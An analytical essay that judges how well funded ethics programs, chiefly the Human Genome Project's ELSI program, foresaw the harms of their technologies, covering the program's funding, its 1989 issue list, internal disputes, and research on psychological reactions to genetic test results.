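# Did funded ethics programs foresee the problems their technologies caused? The record in genomics, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI

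## What the programs were for and how their foresight can be scored

Several large research efforts have paid philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to look for the ethical and social problems of a new technology before they arise. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, set up the best known of these programs in 1990 to study ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The United States later funded centers for the study of nanotechnology in society, and a research center for synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells, included a group of ethicists. AI companies have since built ethics and safety teams.

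These programs partly foresaw the problems their technologies caused. They tended to name the right broad subjects, such as privacy or discrimination, but were much worse at predicting how the harm would come about. Some of the harms they feared turned out to be small. Correct warnings made little difference unless somebody with power over the technology acted on them. The individual cases strengthen parts of this conclusion and weaken others, and it bears on whether money reserved for such work in AI would do any better.

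### Ethics before the fact

Anticipatory ethics is the ethical study of what a technology might do, carried out before the technology is in wide use. Mature technologies are easier to study because their users have already run into problems. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of the internet, where ordinary users found many of the ethical problems. A technology that exists only in laboratories has no such users, so ethicists have to start from a description of its techniques and guesses about the products people will build with them. Brey thinks the effort is worthwhile because early notice gives people time to prepare and researchers can still change course.

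One way to pay for this work is a set-aside, a fixed share of a research budget that the funder reserves for studying the research's safety or its ethical and social effects. With a 5% set-aside, a $200 million program spends $10 million on this work, and the sum grows as the program grows. The scholars do not have to compete with the laboratories for that money, but their income depends on the same budget as the technology they may want to criticize. A set-aside by itself also does not require anyone to act on their findings.

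### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a difficulty with acting early that he called the dilemma of control. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the automobile. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. Today everyone can see those effects, but too many other things depend on the car for it to be changed easily. A later legal article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*,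 explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only once people have turned it into products, spread them widely and built social and economic habits around them.

Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they could correct quickly and cheaply. Croy's objection seems right. Being able to correct a mistake costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. A car maker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution without some idea that cars would pollute the air. Following Collingridge's advice therefore takes a little of the foresight he ruled out. Croy adds that predictability is a matter of degree. Forecasting the consequences of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the automobile in 1908. If so, it makes sense to ask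 how much an ethics program foresaw.

Past forecasts give a rough idea of how much to expect. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts did hardly better than anyone else. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reviewed more than 100 forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. More than half of the events did not occur in the twentieth century, although about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Ethics programs try to predict effects, which are harder to predict on Wise's evidence, so a program that got half of its specific warnings right would have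 done respectably.

### Brey's method

Brey's paper also gives one of the more complete methods for doing anticipatory ethics. It appeared long after the genome program began, so it describes how to do such work carefully but doesn't document what the earlier programs did.

Brey distinguishes two ways of dealing with uncertainty about a technology's future. In the generic approach, which is more cautious, ethicists consider only features that nearly every use of the technology will share. For example, people knew early that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste whatever form it took. In the forecasting approach, ethicists guess at particular devices and uses and then consider what would be wrong with them. This can identify many more problems, but the guesses may be mistaken. Brey prefers the forecasting approach to the extent that the forecasts are reliable.

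The analysis then runs at three levels. At the technology level, the ethicist looks at a whole collection of techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. The artifact level covers the things and procedures that people make with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs, smoke detectors and the irradiation of food. The application level concerns a particular use by particular people in a particular setting. Engineers can tell the ethicist most of what there is to know about the technology itself. For artifacts and applications, the ethicist reads existing forecasts, then surveys or convenes experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing people as well as engineers. If that is not enough, the ethicist makes new forecasts.

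The ethicist then checks each description against a list of values. Brey's list has four main headings (harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good), with entries under them such as bodily harm, informed consent and equal treatment. To apply a value, the ethicist spells out the real-world conditions under which people enjoy it or lose it. Information privacy, for example, becomes the ability to control who gets access to information about oneself. An ethicist could then ask whether people would still have that ability if a future brain scanner made thought processes visible. In the evaluation stage that follows, the ethicist judges how serious each problem is, how likely it is to matter in society, and where values conflict. The results can then go to designers or policymakers, or be used to decide who is responsible for what.

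Brey acknowledges that forecasts will overlook many likely products, that some of the products they describe will never appear, and that no checklist is complete. Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, applied the method in TechEthos, an EU-funded project on climate engineering, digital extended reality and neurotechnologies. They concluded that it relied mainly on experts and needed a wider range of people, treated some of the forecasting work as optional, neglected differences between short-term and long-term impacts, and focused too much on harms and too little on benefits. For foresight, the reliance on experts is probably the most worrying of these problems, since expertise did little to help the forecasters Wise studied.

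### Four questions and four verdicts

Checking whether a warning came true is only part of scoring a program's foresight. The same four questions apply to every case:

1. Did the program name the harm in advance, and how specifically?
2. Did the harm occur, and on what scale?
3. Did the program change the outcome?
4. Who saw the harm first?

The first two answers determine which of four verdicts a case receives. A *hit* is a harm that a program named in advance and that later occurred on a scale that mattered. A *partial hit* is a harm that occurred after the program had named its general category but not its cause or route. A *false alarm* is a harm that a program warned of but that did not occur or was much smaller than feared. A *miss* is a harm that occurred but that the program had not named. The scoring is this reference's own, and another reader could fairly score some cases differently.

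Collingridge's example of the automobile can illustrate the terms. Suppose a panel had issued warnings about cars in 1908. "Exhaust will foul the air of cities" would be a hit. "Cars will damage health" would be a partial hit, because they did but the panel didn't say how. A warning that the human body could not endure forty miles an hour would be a false alarm. Failing to mention lead in gasoline would be a miss.

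People use the phrase "false alarm" too freely. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had overreacted. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases passed, including the 1976 American decision to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third scientists had not settled the matter. The count is low partly because Hansen and Tickner required a regulator to have acted. That excluded the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which large studies failed to find and which counts as a false alarm by the definition used here.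 Their main caution still holds, though. A lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, and a case should be left undecided while the science is unsettled.

### What a percentage can hide

Suppose a program publishes a list of 20 possible harms. Over the following years, 12 of them occur, along with 3 that weren't on the list. The program foresaw 12 of the 15 harms that occurred, or 80%, and 12 of its 20 warnings came true, or 60%. The first figure measures how completely the program foresaw the harms, and the second measures how reliable its warnings were. A program can raise the first figure by listing every harm it can think of, but the second will usually fall.

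Vagueness raises both figures. If the same program grouped its 20 harms under five headings, such as "health", "privacy" and "fairness", with four harms under each, all five warnings would count as correct as long as one harm under each heading occurred. The 3 harms missing from the longer list would very likely fit under one of the headings, so the program would appear to have foreseen all 15, even though its list had become less useful. A warning in 1908 that "cars will damage health" would have been correct, but an oil refiner could not have learned from it that lead was a danger. Brey's checklist has an entry for "harms to society". If the checklist were scored as a set of forecasts, which Brey never intended, it would do almost perfectly on any technology.

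The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes a better test than accuracy, which is whether a forecast leads people to make better decisions than they would have made without it. A warning that gives only a broad heading rarely helps anyone decide, so these partial hits should be counted separately. If the program in the example had named the cause or route in only 5 of its 12 correct warnings, its strict score would be 5 of 15 harms (33%) and 5 of 20 warnings (25%). The other 7 warnings, which gave only a broad heading, account for the rest of the original 80% and 60%. Counting also gives every harm equal weight, although one missed harm that affects millions of people can matter more than a dozen small hits.

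### Why the record is hard to read

A *self-defeating forecast* is a warning that looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. The standard example is scientists' warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and ozone over the middle latitudes fell by only 5 to 6%. Someone who didn't know about the treaty might call the warning exaggerated. NASA Earth Observatory's *What Might Have Been* describes a simulation in which emissions instead kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost 67% of its ozone. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists involved, cautioned that the exact quantities might be off, but the difference between the two outcomes is too large for such errors to change the conclusion.

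Ethics programs have nothing as good as an atmospheric model, because no simulation can rerun a country without one of its privacy laws. The best substitute is usually to look at how common the harm was before a law took effect, or in places that never passed one. If the harm was already rare before the law, the law cannot explain why, and the warning begins to look like a false alarm, unless it had already changed people's behavior in some other way. Without such evidence, defenders of any failed warning could say that it had prevented the harm.

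Hindsight causes a different problem, because a reader who knows what happened can go back to a long report and find a sentence that seems to fit. Official reports may be especially open to this. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than those from other sources, though their success rates were similar. The fairest reading is the one a person could have made before the outcome was known. Hindsight also makes every miss look like negligence, so it helps to ask who saw the harm first. If a journalist or a patients' group published a warning while the program was running, the harm was foreseeable and the miss counts against the program. If nobody did, Collingridge's dilemma may be enough to explain the miss.

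Separating what a program found from what people in the wider field already knew is often even harder. The genome program worked from a list of issues that dates from 1989, and any such list draws on worries already in circulation. This report credits a program only with work that it funded or staffed. A program that repeated someone else's warning gets no credit for seeing the harm first, but it may still have changed the outcome, for example by paying for the study that persuaded a legislature. This rule leaves out indirect influence, such as that of a scholar who trained on a program's grant and years later helped to draft a law for somebody else. Such influence may be considerable, but nobody can trace it reliably, so the verdicts may be somewhat harsher than the programs deserve.

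## The ethics program of the Human Genome Project

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Answering a reporter's question at a press conference, he announced that part of the budget would pay for studies of the project's effects on society. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said.

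According to Juengst's *Self-Critical Federal Science* (1996), this set-aside surprised the congressional subcommittee in charge of NIH's budget as much as it surprised the biologists, although many people believe that Congress imposed it. Eric Juengst ran the NIH branch that awarded the ethics grants from 1990 to 1994, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Two 1988 planning studies, by the National Research Council and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had already discussed ethical problems, including the use of test results to deny people opportunities, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on them.

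### The money

NIH gave the ELSI program 3% of its genome budget in fiscal year 1990, 4.7% in 1991 and an average of 5.1% from 1992 to 1995, according to the *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). NHGRI is the NIH center that Watson directed, and was called the National Center for Human Genome Research (NCHGR) until 1997. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, set aside no money for ELSI until Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials about it at a hearing in 1989. It then contributed 3% of its own genome budget.

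In June 1993 Congress required NIH by law to spend "not less than 5 percent" of the genome center's budget on ethical and legal issues. NIH was already spending about that much, so the law changed little at first, but it prevented later directors from cutting the share below 5 percent on their own.

The program's annual funding grew about fifteenfold in dollars over three decades. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports $1.57 million for 1990, $18.9 million for 2016 and $23 million for 2021, when the share was 5.26%. These sums were still small compared with spending on the science. Juengst remarks that the program had paid out about $10 million by 1993, as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year alone.

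### The list of December 1989

A working group on ethics led by Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, first met formally in September 1989 and finished a plan that December. In NCHGR's *Report of the Working Group on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues*, the members backed a program that would "anticipate problems before they arise" and suggest ways to prevent them. They wanted research in nine areas.

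| Area | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Insurance, employment, criminal justice, education, adoption, the military |
| Effects on the individual | Stigma, ostracism, labeling, psychological responses |
| Privacy | Ownership and control of information, consent |
| Genetic counseling | Prenatal tests, tests before symptoms, carrier tests, tests with no remedy, tests for disorders involving many genes, population screening |
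| Reproductive decisions | Effect on the options available, use in making decisions |
| Medical practice | Staff qualifications, quality control, education of patients, education of the public |
| Past uses and misuses | Eugenics, sickle-cell screening, behavioral genetics |
| Commercialization | Intellectual property, property rights, openness among scientists, access to data |
| Philosophical questions | Responsibility, free will, the concept of genetic disease |

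That makes 34 entries, plus a catch-all for other unfair uses "to be identified". Six name an institution that might use genetic information unfairly, and the insurance entry covers six kinds of policy, including automobile insurance. Another six concern a type of testing, with cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease as examples, and three refer to something that had already gone wrong. A legislator or a clinic could have acted on these 15. The other 19 do little more than name a topic. The only entries under privacy, which soon became one of the program's main priorities, are "ownership and control of genetic information" and "consent issues". Neither phrase specifies who might get hold of the information, or how. Read as warnings, the entries on insurers and employers could count as hits, while those on privacy could hardly count as more than partial hits.

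The working group was listing topics for grant applicants, not making forecasts, and its one real prediction was about timing. The members expected genetics to produce tests first and treatments only later, and they thought the "most deleterious consequences" would come in between: discrimination, loss of jobs or insurance, stigma and psychological distress. They expected most of these problems to disappear once an illness had an effective treatment.

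This prediction is far more specific than the list. It implies that tests for untreatable diseases will do the most harm, and that the harm will fade as treatments become available. This fits distress over test results better than it fits the other harms. A treatment gives a worried patient something to do, but an insurer may still want to avoid that patient, especially if the treatment is expensive. A treatment also cannot make a leaked DNA record private again.

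Few of the issues on the list were new. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, points out that in 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment had published a study of genetic testing by employers, and that other bodies had covered or were covering criminal justice and commercialization. The program can therefore seldom be credited with identifying a harm first.

In January 1991 the genome center's report to Congress, *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Human Genome Research* (NCHGR 1991), narrowed the nine areas to three priorities: privacy, the introduction of new tests into clinics, and fairness. As a set of warnings, the report was more useful than the 1989 list because it attached policy options to each priority. One was to amend the federal law on employee benefits to restrain employers who insure their own workers. But patents, which the 1989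 list explicitly mentions, did not become a priority. Hanna describes intellectual property as an issue the working group "missed", and reports one member's explanation that the group thought other staff at the center were handling commercialization.

### What the list left out

The list has no entry on altering the genes of embryos, probably because another NIH committee was already handling the subject. *Splicing Life*, a presidential commission's report on gene therapy from the early 1980s, distinguished changes to a patient's ordinary body cells from heritable changes to sperm, eggs and their precursors. A subcommittee of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee then took up gene therapy. Hanna recounts that its chairman, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, testified in 1989 that 17 reports on gene therapy already existed and there was little need for another. He thought genetic testing deserved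 the attention instead. His advice was sensible, but the subcommittee's own guidelines covered only therapy on body cells.

The program did give some attention to inherited changes. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who both directed it, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that it funded early projects on the dangers of enhancing the human germline, which some people then considered fanciful. Those projects now inform the debate about CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. Boyer and McEwen have some interest in saying so, but the grants are a matter of record. The omission from the list therefore matters less than it might seem to.

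The 1989 list included no question about whose DNA researchers would study, a miss that is harder to excuse. Genetic research data have come mostly from people of European descent, so findings based on them can be less reliable for everyone else. A related problem arose in the mid-1990s, when it emerged that most of the first reference sequence would come from one person's DNA. Some ELSI scholars objected, partly because they thought a sequence meant to represent humanity should not depend on one person, and the project recruited more donors. The program later funded much work on genetic differences between populations, but Boyer and McEwen describe that work as mainly about stigma and consent in the groups studied, rather than the exclusion of other groups. Hanna thought that a more diverse working group might have put other issues on the agenda, and she noted that the first grants, worth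 nearly $900,000, went to eight white men.

Another gap in the list led to what Juengst considers the program's greatest success. Scientists hunting for disease genes often study large, scattered families, and the federal rules on human research did not cover the questions this raised. At a conference the program funded in February 1991, scientists and members of patients' groups asked whether a researcher may use one relative to recruit another, and whether participants have a right to early results that may turn out to be wrong. A second meeting, in 1992, showed that research teams had each worked out their own, conflicting answers. In 1993 NIH added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it supplied to every research ethics board in the country, and a national alliance of patients' groups turned the same points into questions for families to ask researchers.

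Juengst stresses that this subject was not on the original agenda. That slightly overstates the case, since the agenda included "consent issues", but the working group had not described the problem in 1989. The program found it by paying people with different experience to meet and talk.

### Critics of the set-aside

Some scientists thought the ethics program was a waste of money. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidize the "vacuous pronunciamentos" of self-styled ethicists. Watson replied that the issues were already public, and the official asked why he would magnify and publicize them further.

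Other observers called the set-aside an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson paid so that Congress would leave the science alone. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group. According to Dolan and colleagues, she reported that Watson told a genetics policy meeting he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done", with Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, as its leader. Andrews had left the program in a dispute by the time she published her account, and the choice of leader suggests that Watson was at least partly joking. His conduct also fits the remark poorly. According to Hanna, he felt strongly that the group should include Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was skeptical of the genome project, and he urged the group to seek money for trials of cystic fibrosis testing.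 He may well have had political motives too, but the grants paid for the same research regardless.

A more serious charge against a program that is supposed to foresee harm is that it depended on the genome budget. Critics feared that the grants would buy off people who might otherwise object, and the Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not ask NIH for money. Juengst answers that scholars who fail to get a grant, or refuse to apply for one, have biases of their own. Scholars chose their own topics, and outside reviewers judged the applications. NIH cancelled one conference grant that reviewers had approved, but reinstated it after a national controversy. One geneticist called the program the only one in federal science that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst also lists grantees who went on to criticize genome research itself, such as the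 sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who analyzed the metaphors that scientists used to promote it.

These are good answers to the worry that NIH would punish a critical grantee, but they are weaker on the choice of questions. Juengst concedes that the program could not sponsor a discussion of whether the Human Genome Project was worth its cost compared with other uses of public money. He thinks this may be appropriate, since nobody would trust an answer funded by the project to be objective. But the program therefore took the value of the research for granted and looked for harm mostly in how people would use the results.

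Some clinical geneticists had the opposite complaint, that special funding made genetics look uniquely dangerous. Doctors already used tests that became available before treatments did, such as the HIV test, without making a special issue of them. Juengst largely agrees that genetic tests are not new in kind, but he argues that the public's tendency to treat genes as destiny and the history of eugenics set them apart. He also mentions a more radical reply, which a National Academy of Sciences panel had endorsed, that if genetics is not special, NIH should fund this kind of study for all of its research.

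### A grants program or a commission

The program changed most in response to the criticism that it could not make policy. In April 1992 a House committee reported that the ELSI programs had no process for turning research into recommendations to Congress, and it called for an advisory commission.

Hanna, a health policy consultant, made the fullest criticism of the program's approach to policy. The genome center had promised sound policy on the confidentiality of test results, access to counseling, the quality of tests and the duties of doctors. She thought these goals were large even for a whole government, yet the center had given them to a working group of seven people who had no authority and no clear route to anyone who did. The grants could not make up for this. Reviewers judged each application on its merits, so nobody made sure that the most pressing issues got attention. Only people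 who could write a grant application had any say in the agenda, and their findings appeared in journals that few policymakers read. Her model was the presidential commission that produced *Splicing Life*, which held public hearings and wrote readable reports. *Splicing Life* calmed the argument over gene therapy and helped to prevent hasty legislation.

Juengst thought the lack of a fixed route to policy was a strength. He called the program an "un-commission", meaning a lasting network of scholars who take their findings to whichever body can act on them. They might approach a medical association about one problem and a federal agency about another. Commissions, he argued, are temporary and captive to politics while they last. Hanna's own history offers some support. The commission's report on genetic screening identified the right issues but languished for eight years. A later bioethics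 committee serving Congress collapsed over abortion before issuing a single report.

Later events soon weakened two of Hanna's examples. She noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, had adopted none of the working group's proposals on genetic discrimination, but it accepted the main one in March 1995. She also expected the program's trials of cystic fibrosis testing to add little to the policy debate, because by early 1993 the test had become cheap and accurate and much of the argument had subsided. The trials did come late, but Boyer and McEwen report that an NIH conference based its recommendations on the trials' results in 1997, and that two medical associations then used those recommendations in their guidelines. Hanna was right that the program was slow, but she may have underrated how much slow research can influence decisions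 made by doctors rather than legislators.

### The dispute of 1996

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, at first tried to strengthen the working group. At a meeting that December he argued that it should become a more effective policymaking body, and he paid for two staff positions out of the budget for his own new laboratories. Juengst considered this a mistake, because it drew energy away from the grantees.

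The arrangement broke down within three years. Dolan and colleagues recount that early in 1996 Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews, who had become chair in 1995, resigned in February and accused the genome center of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without its consent. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, wanted the group to be independent of the center. He called the division of money, 95% for the science and 5% for its social consequences, "particularly absurd" and suggested 50:50.

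On April 30 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed an outside committee to evaluate the program. In December the committee concluded that the working group's mandate was "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It recommended that NIH coordinate its own work on the ethics of genetic studies, that a restructured committee oversee the ELSI grants, and that a new federal committee, attached to the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, take over policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and by 1997 its work had ended.

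On one reading, Collins used the evaluation to get rid of a group that had begun to behave like an independent commission, with its own task forces and agenda. The advisory groups that followed it mostly reviewed grants and suggested research priorities. On the other, policy work moved to bodies better placed to do it. The Secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, and its successor advised on genetics policy until 2011. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of a routine five-year planning process.

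"Routine" is hard to accept entirely, since Collins appointed the committee within three months of Andrews's resignation. But the House committee and Hanna had both reached much the same diagnosis as his committee years earlier, and Collins had funded the group before he fell out with it. Perhaps a real flaw in the program's design gave him a respectable way out of a quarrel. After 1997, the scholars who studied the problems and the committees that advised on policy belonged to separate bodies. Dolan and colleagues doubt that many of those committees were truly independent of NIH.

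Later events partly support both sides of the argument about commissions. The policy committees were set up and dissolved, as Juengst had predicted, while the grants continued but never gained the authority that Hanna thought the program needed. Dolan and colleagues propose that agencies outside NIH make policy and that ELSI research not have to prove a direct effect on it, provided that somebody is responsible for taking the findings to people who can use them. That division seems sensible, but it depends on there being an outside agency that will consider the findings.

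### From the review of 2000 to the present

In February 2000 a group of experts led by Walters published a second evaluation, NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs*. NIH and the Department of Energy had by then spent more than $76 million on over 285 projects. The reviewers credited the programs with founding a new field of research and with some influence on medical practice and state law. They found too few studies by economists, anthropologists and philosophers, and very few lead investigators from racial or ethnic minorities. They wanted more attention to emerging subjects such as genetic enhancement and embryo testing. They also found no effective system for tracking what a grant had produced after it ended. Without one, NIH could not easily check whether its grantees' warnings had come true.

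The Department of Energy later closed its program, but NIH's continues, and its form has changed little. An NHGRI staff proposal, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (May 2026), would renew the main calls for grant applications with only minor changes of wording. The four research areas are the design of genomic research, its use in health care, people's values and beliefs about genomics, and the role of institutions.

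Conditions around the program have changed much more. In 2025 NIH and the National Science Foundation terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Those figures cover all fields and don't show how ELSI fared. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) describes the program's own difficulties. The program has run for 35 years and supported more than 600 projects, but the institute has lost its communications staff and cannot update its website. Its outside advisers thought it imperative to tell scholars that ELSI research "is valued and research funding continues to be available", which suggests that some scholars had begun to doubt it. They also asked NIH for clear guidance on health disparities research, because universities were handling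 it very differently.

Hutter (2026), the institute's acting director, describes its current policies in *Inside Extramural*. The institute now commits the full cost of many grants at the start, partly because it has fewer staff to manage them. Researchers who want to focus on a particular population must show that the focus is scientifically justified and directly relevant to the health outcome they are studying. How strictly NIH applies that rule will affect research on the groups missing from genetic data.

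The institute is also issuing fewer calls on specific topics and relying more on projects that researchers propose themselves. This could make it harder for program staff who foresee a problem to get anyone to work on it. The cystic fibrosis trials and later studies of tests for cancer risk both began with calls on specific topics, and in each case the program then brought the grantees together as a consortium.

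## Psychological harm from genetic test results

The 1989 working group counted psychological distress among the likely harms of genetic testing. Bioethicists feared that people who learned their genetic risks would be overwhelmed by depression or anxiety, that others would stigmatize them, and that anyone with a bad result might see it as fate and stop trying to shape the future. In *Are the concerns about consumer genetic tests overblown?*, Parens and Appelbaum (2019) wrote, "Those concerns were overblown." Erik Parens, a bioethicist, and Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, have both long worked in the field they were judging. The evidence mostly supports them on depression and anxiety, but it is much thinner on stigma and fatalism because most studies have relied on questionnaires about mood.

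### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease made the forecast of psychological harm plausible. It is a fatal brain disorder that usually begins in middle age, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In 1983 researchers found roughly where the gene lies. From 1986 clinics could compare DNA from several relatives and tell a healthy person, often with at least 96% confidence, whether they would develop the disease, but the clinics had no treatment to offer.

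Nancy Wexler, who led the working group, also directed the testing program at Columbia University. *The Tiresias complex* (Wexler, 1992) describes people who came for testing to end their uncertainty and who all hoped for good news. They could say exactly what they would do if they were free of the disease, but were vaguer about what they would do if they were not. Some of those who most hated the uncertainty also most dreaded the disease, so they were likely to take a bad result hardest. Wexler thought that clinics had too few trained counselors and would be in danger of "making grave mistakes" once a simpler test increased demand. Suicide was also a reasonable fear, since people with Huntington's disease are at notably higher risk of it than the general population (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021, *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study*).

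Four months after Wexler's article, *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) reported on 135 people in Canada's testing program, all of whom had counseling before and after the test. The 37 who learned that their risk had gone up were no more distressed during the next year than they had been beforehand. After a year, the 40 whose tests gave no useful answer were more depressed than either of the other groups, including those who got bad news.

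Average results cannot rule out rare disasters. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts* gathered reports from testing centers on 4,527 people. Of these, 0.97% had come to serious harm: five had killed themselves, 21 had attempted suicide and 18 had entered a hospital for psychiatric reasons. All five who died already had signs of Huntington's disease, so the test may not have been the cause. But of the 13 people who had no symptoms and came to harm within a year, 11 had received bad news. In the Canadian program, 37 of the 95 people who got a clear answer had received bad news. If that proportion held worldwide, about five of the 13 would be expected to have received bad news by chance, so the results probably contributed to the harm.

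### The REVEAL trial

The ε4 version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. In the 1990s, expert groups advised against testing healthy people for it, partly because of the emotional effects. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested that advice in a trial called REVEAL. Between 2000 and 2003 they recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's, and randomly assigned 111 to learn their APOE result and 51 not to. Both groups saw a chart of the risk that relatives of Alzheimer's patients face, so the comparison separates the effect of the gene result from that of having an affected parent.

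| Average score (range) | Not told | Told they had ε4 | Told they did not | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after 12 months (0–63) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 16 |
| Depression after 12 months (0–60) | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16 to 20 |
| Distress about the test after 6 weeks (0–75) | 6.7 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Distress about the test after 12 months (0–75) | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 20 |

Over the year, people with ε4 scored 3.7 points higher on distress about the test than people without it, less than the 5 points the researchers regarded as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient. Of the people who were not told their result, 16% dropped out, compared with 5% of those who were told, which suggests that withholding the result bothered people more than learning it did.

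Thirteen people had scores high enough during the trial for staff to check on them: three who had not learned their result, four who had learned they did not carry ε4, and six who had learned they did. All of them blamed something other than the test, such as a family illness or stress at work. Two of the six were among only three people in the disclosure group who had inherited ε4 from both parents, which carries the highest risk. Three people are too few to support any conclusion, so REVEAL provides almost no evidence about how people respond to the worst results.

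The participants were also unusually resilient. Of 301 people who took part in a first telephone interview, 139 dropped out or were ineligible before random assignment. The researchers excluded anyone with high anxiety or depression scores. Those who remained averaged nearly 17 years of education, and 94% were white. Each had attended a 90-minute group session and met a genetic counselor. Green and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to screened volunteers who ask for the information and get counseling with it, and they add that only larger and longer studies could detect rare or delayed reactions.

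### Cancer, heart disease and whole genomes

Studies of other diseases mostly agree with REVEAL. *A Systematic Review of the Psychological Implications of Genetic Testing* (Oliveri, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) compared 20 studies of testing for cancer, 18 for neurodegenerative disease and 9 for cardiovascular disease. It found no significant increase in distress and no loss of quality of life, except in Huntington's disease, where carriers suffered from depression, hopelessness and suicidal thoughts. But the Huntington's studies conflict. A Belgian team found less depression and anxiety five years after the test than before it, while a Dutch team found that carriers grew more hopeless and a Swedish team found that they thought about suicide more often.

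*Psychosocial Impact of Predictive Genetic Testing in Hereditary Heart Diseases* (Bordet, Brice and colleagues, 2020) reports a French study that followed 264 relatives of people with inherited heart disease through testing. Their anxiety rose while they waited for the result and then returned to its starting level. Yet 12.4% said that their work or family life had changed for the worse, and more than half of these had tested negative. In a second group of 253 people, tested more than four years earlier on average, 18.7% reported such changes, and three quarters of these carried the mutation. The study had no comparison group of untested relatives, so it cannot show how many of these changes the test caused. Hardly anyone in either group regretted being tested.

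Newer tests read a person's whole genome, or the part that codes for proteins (the exome), and can reveal risks that nobody was looking for. *The Psychosocial Impact of Receiving Whole Genome and Whole Exome Sequencing Results* (Albu, Ciucă and Moldovan, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of adults who received these results. Negative reactions were frequent but usually mild, and many people were pleased to know more about their health. People who had genetic counseling felt less uncertain. The review excluded tests during pregnancy, tests of children and the reactions of parents.

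### The charge of exaggeration

In 2013 Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian health-law scholar, and three colleagues argued that the social harms of genetics, including distress and harms from insurers and gene patents, had been rarer and milder than predicted. Governments had meanwhile acted on these fears. Some jurisdictions banned tests sold directly to the public, and a German law allowed only licensed health professionals to provide genetic testing.

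Caulfield and colleagues suspected some "ELSI hype", meaning that scholars who study harm were exaggerating it, probably unintentionally. The possible causes were scholars' need for grants, their biases, and journalists' preference for urgent problems over doubtful ones. They presented this as a hypothesis that needed research. They did not think the money had been wasted, because they credited ELSI programs with a healthy habit of skeptical scrutiny.

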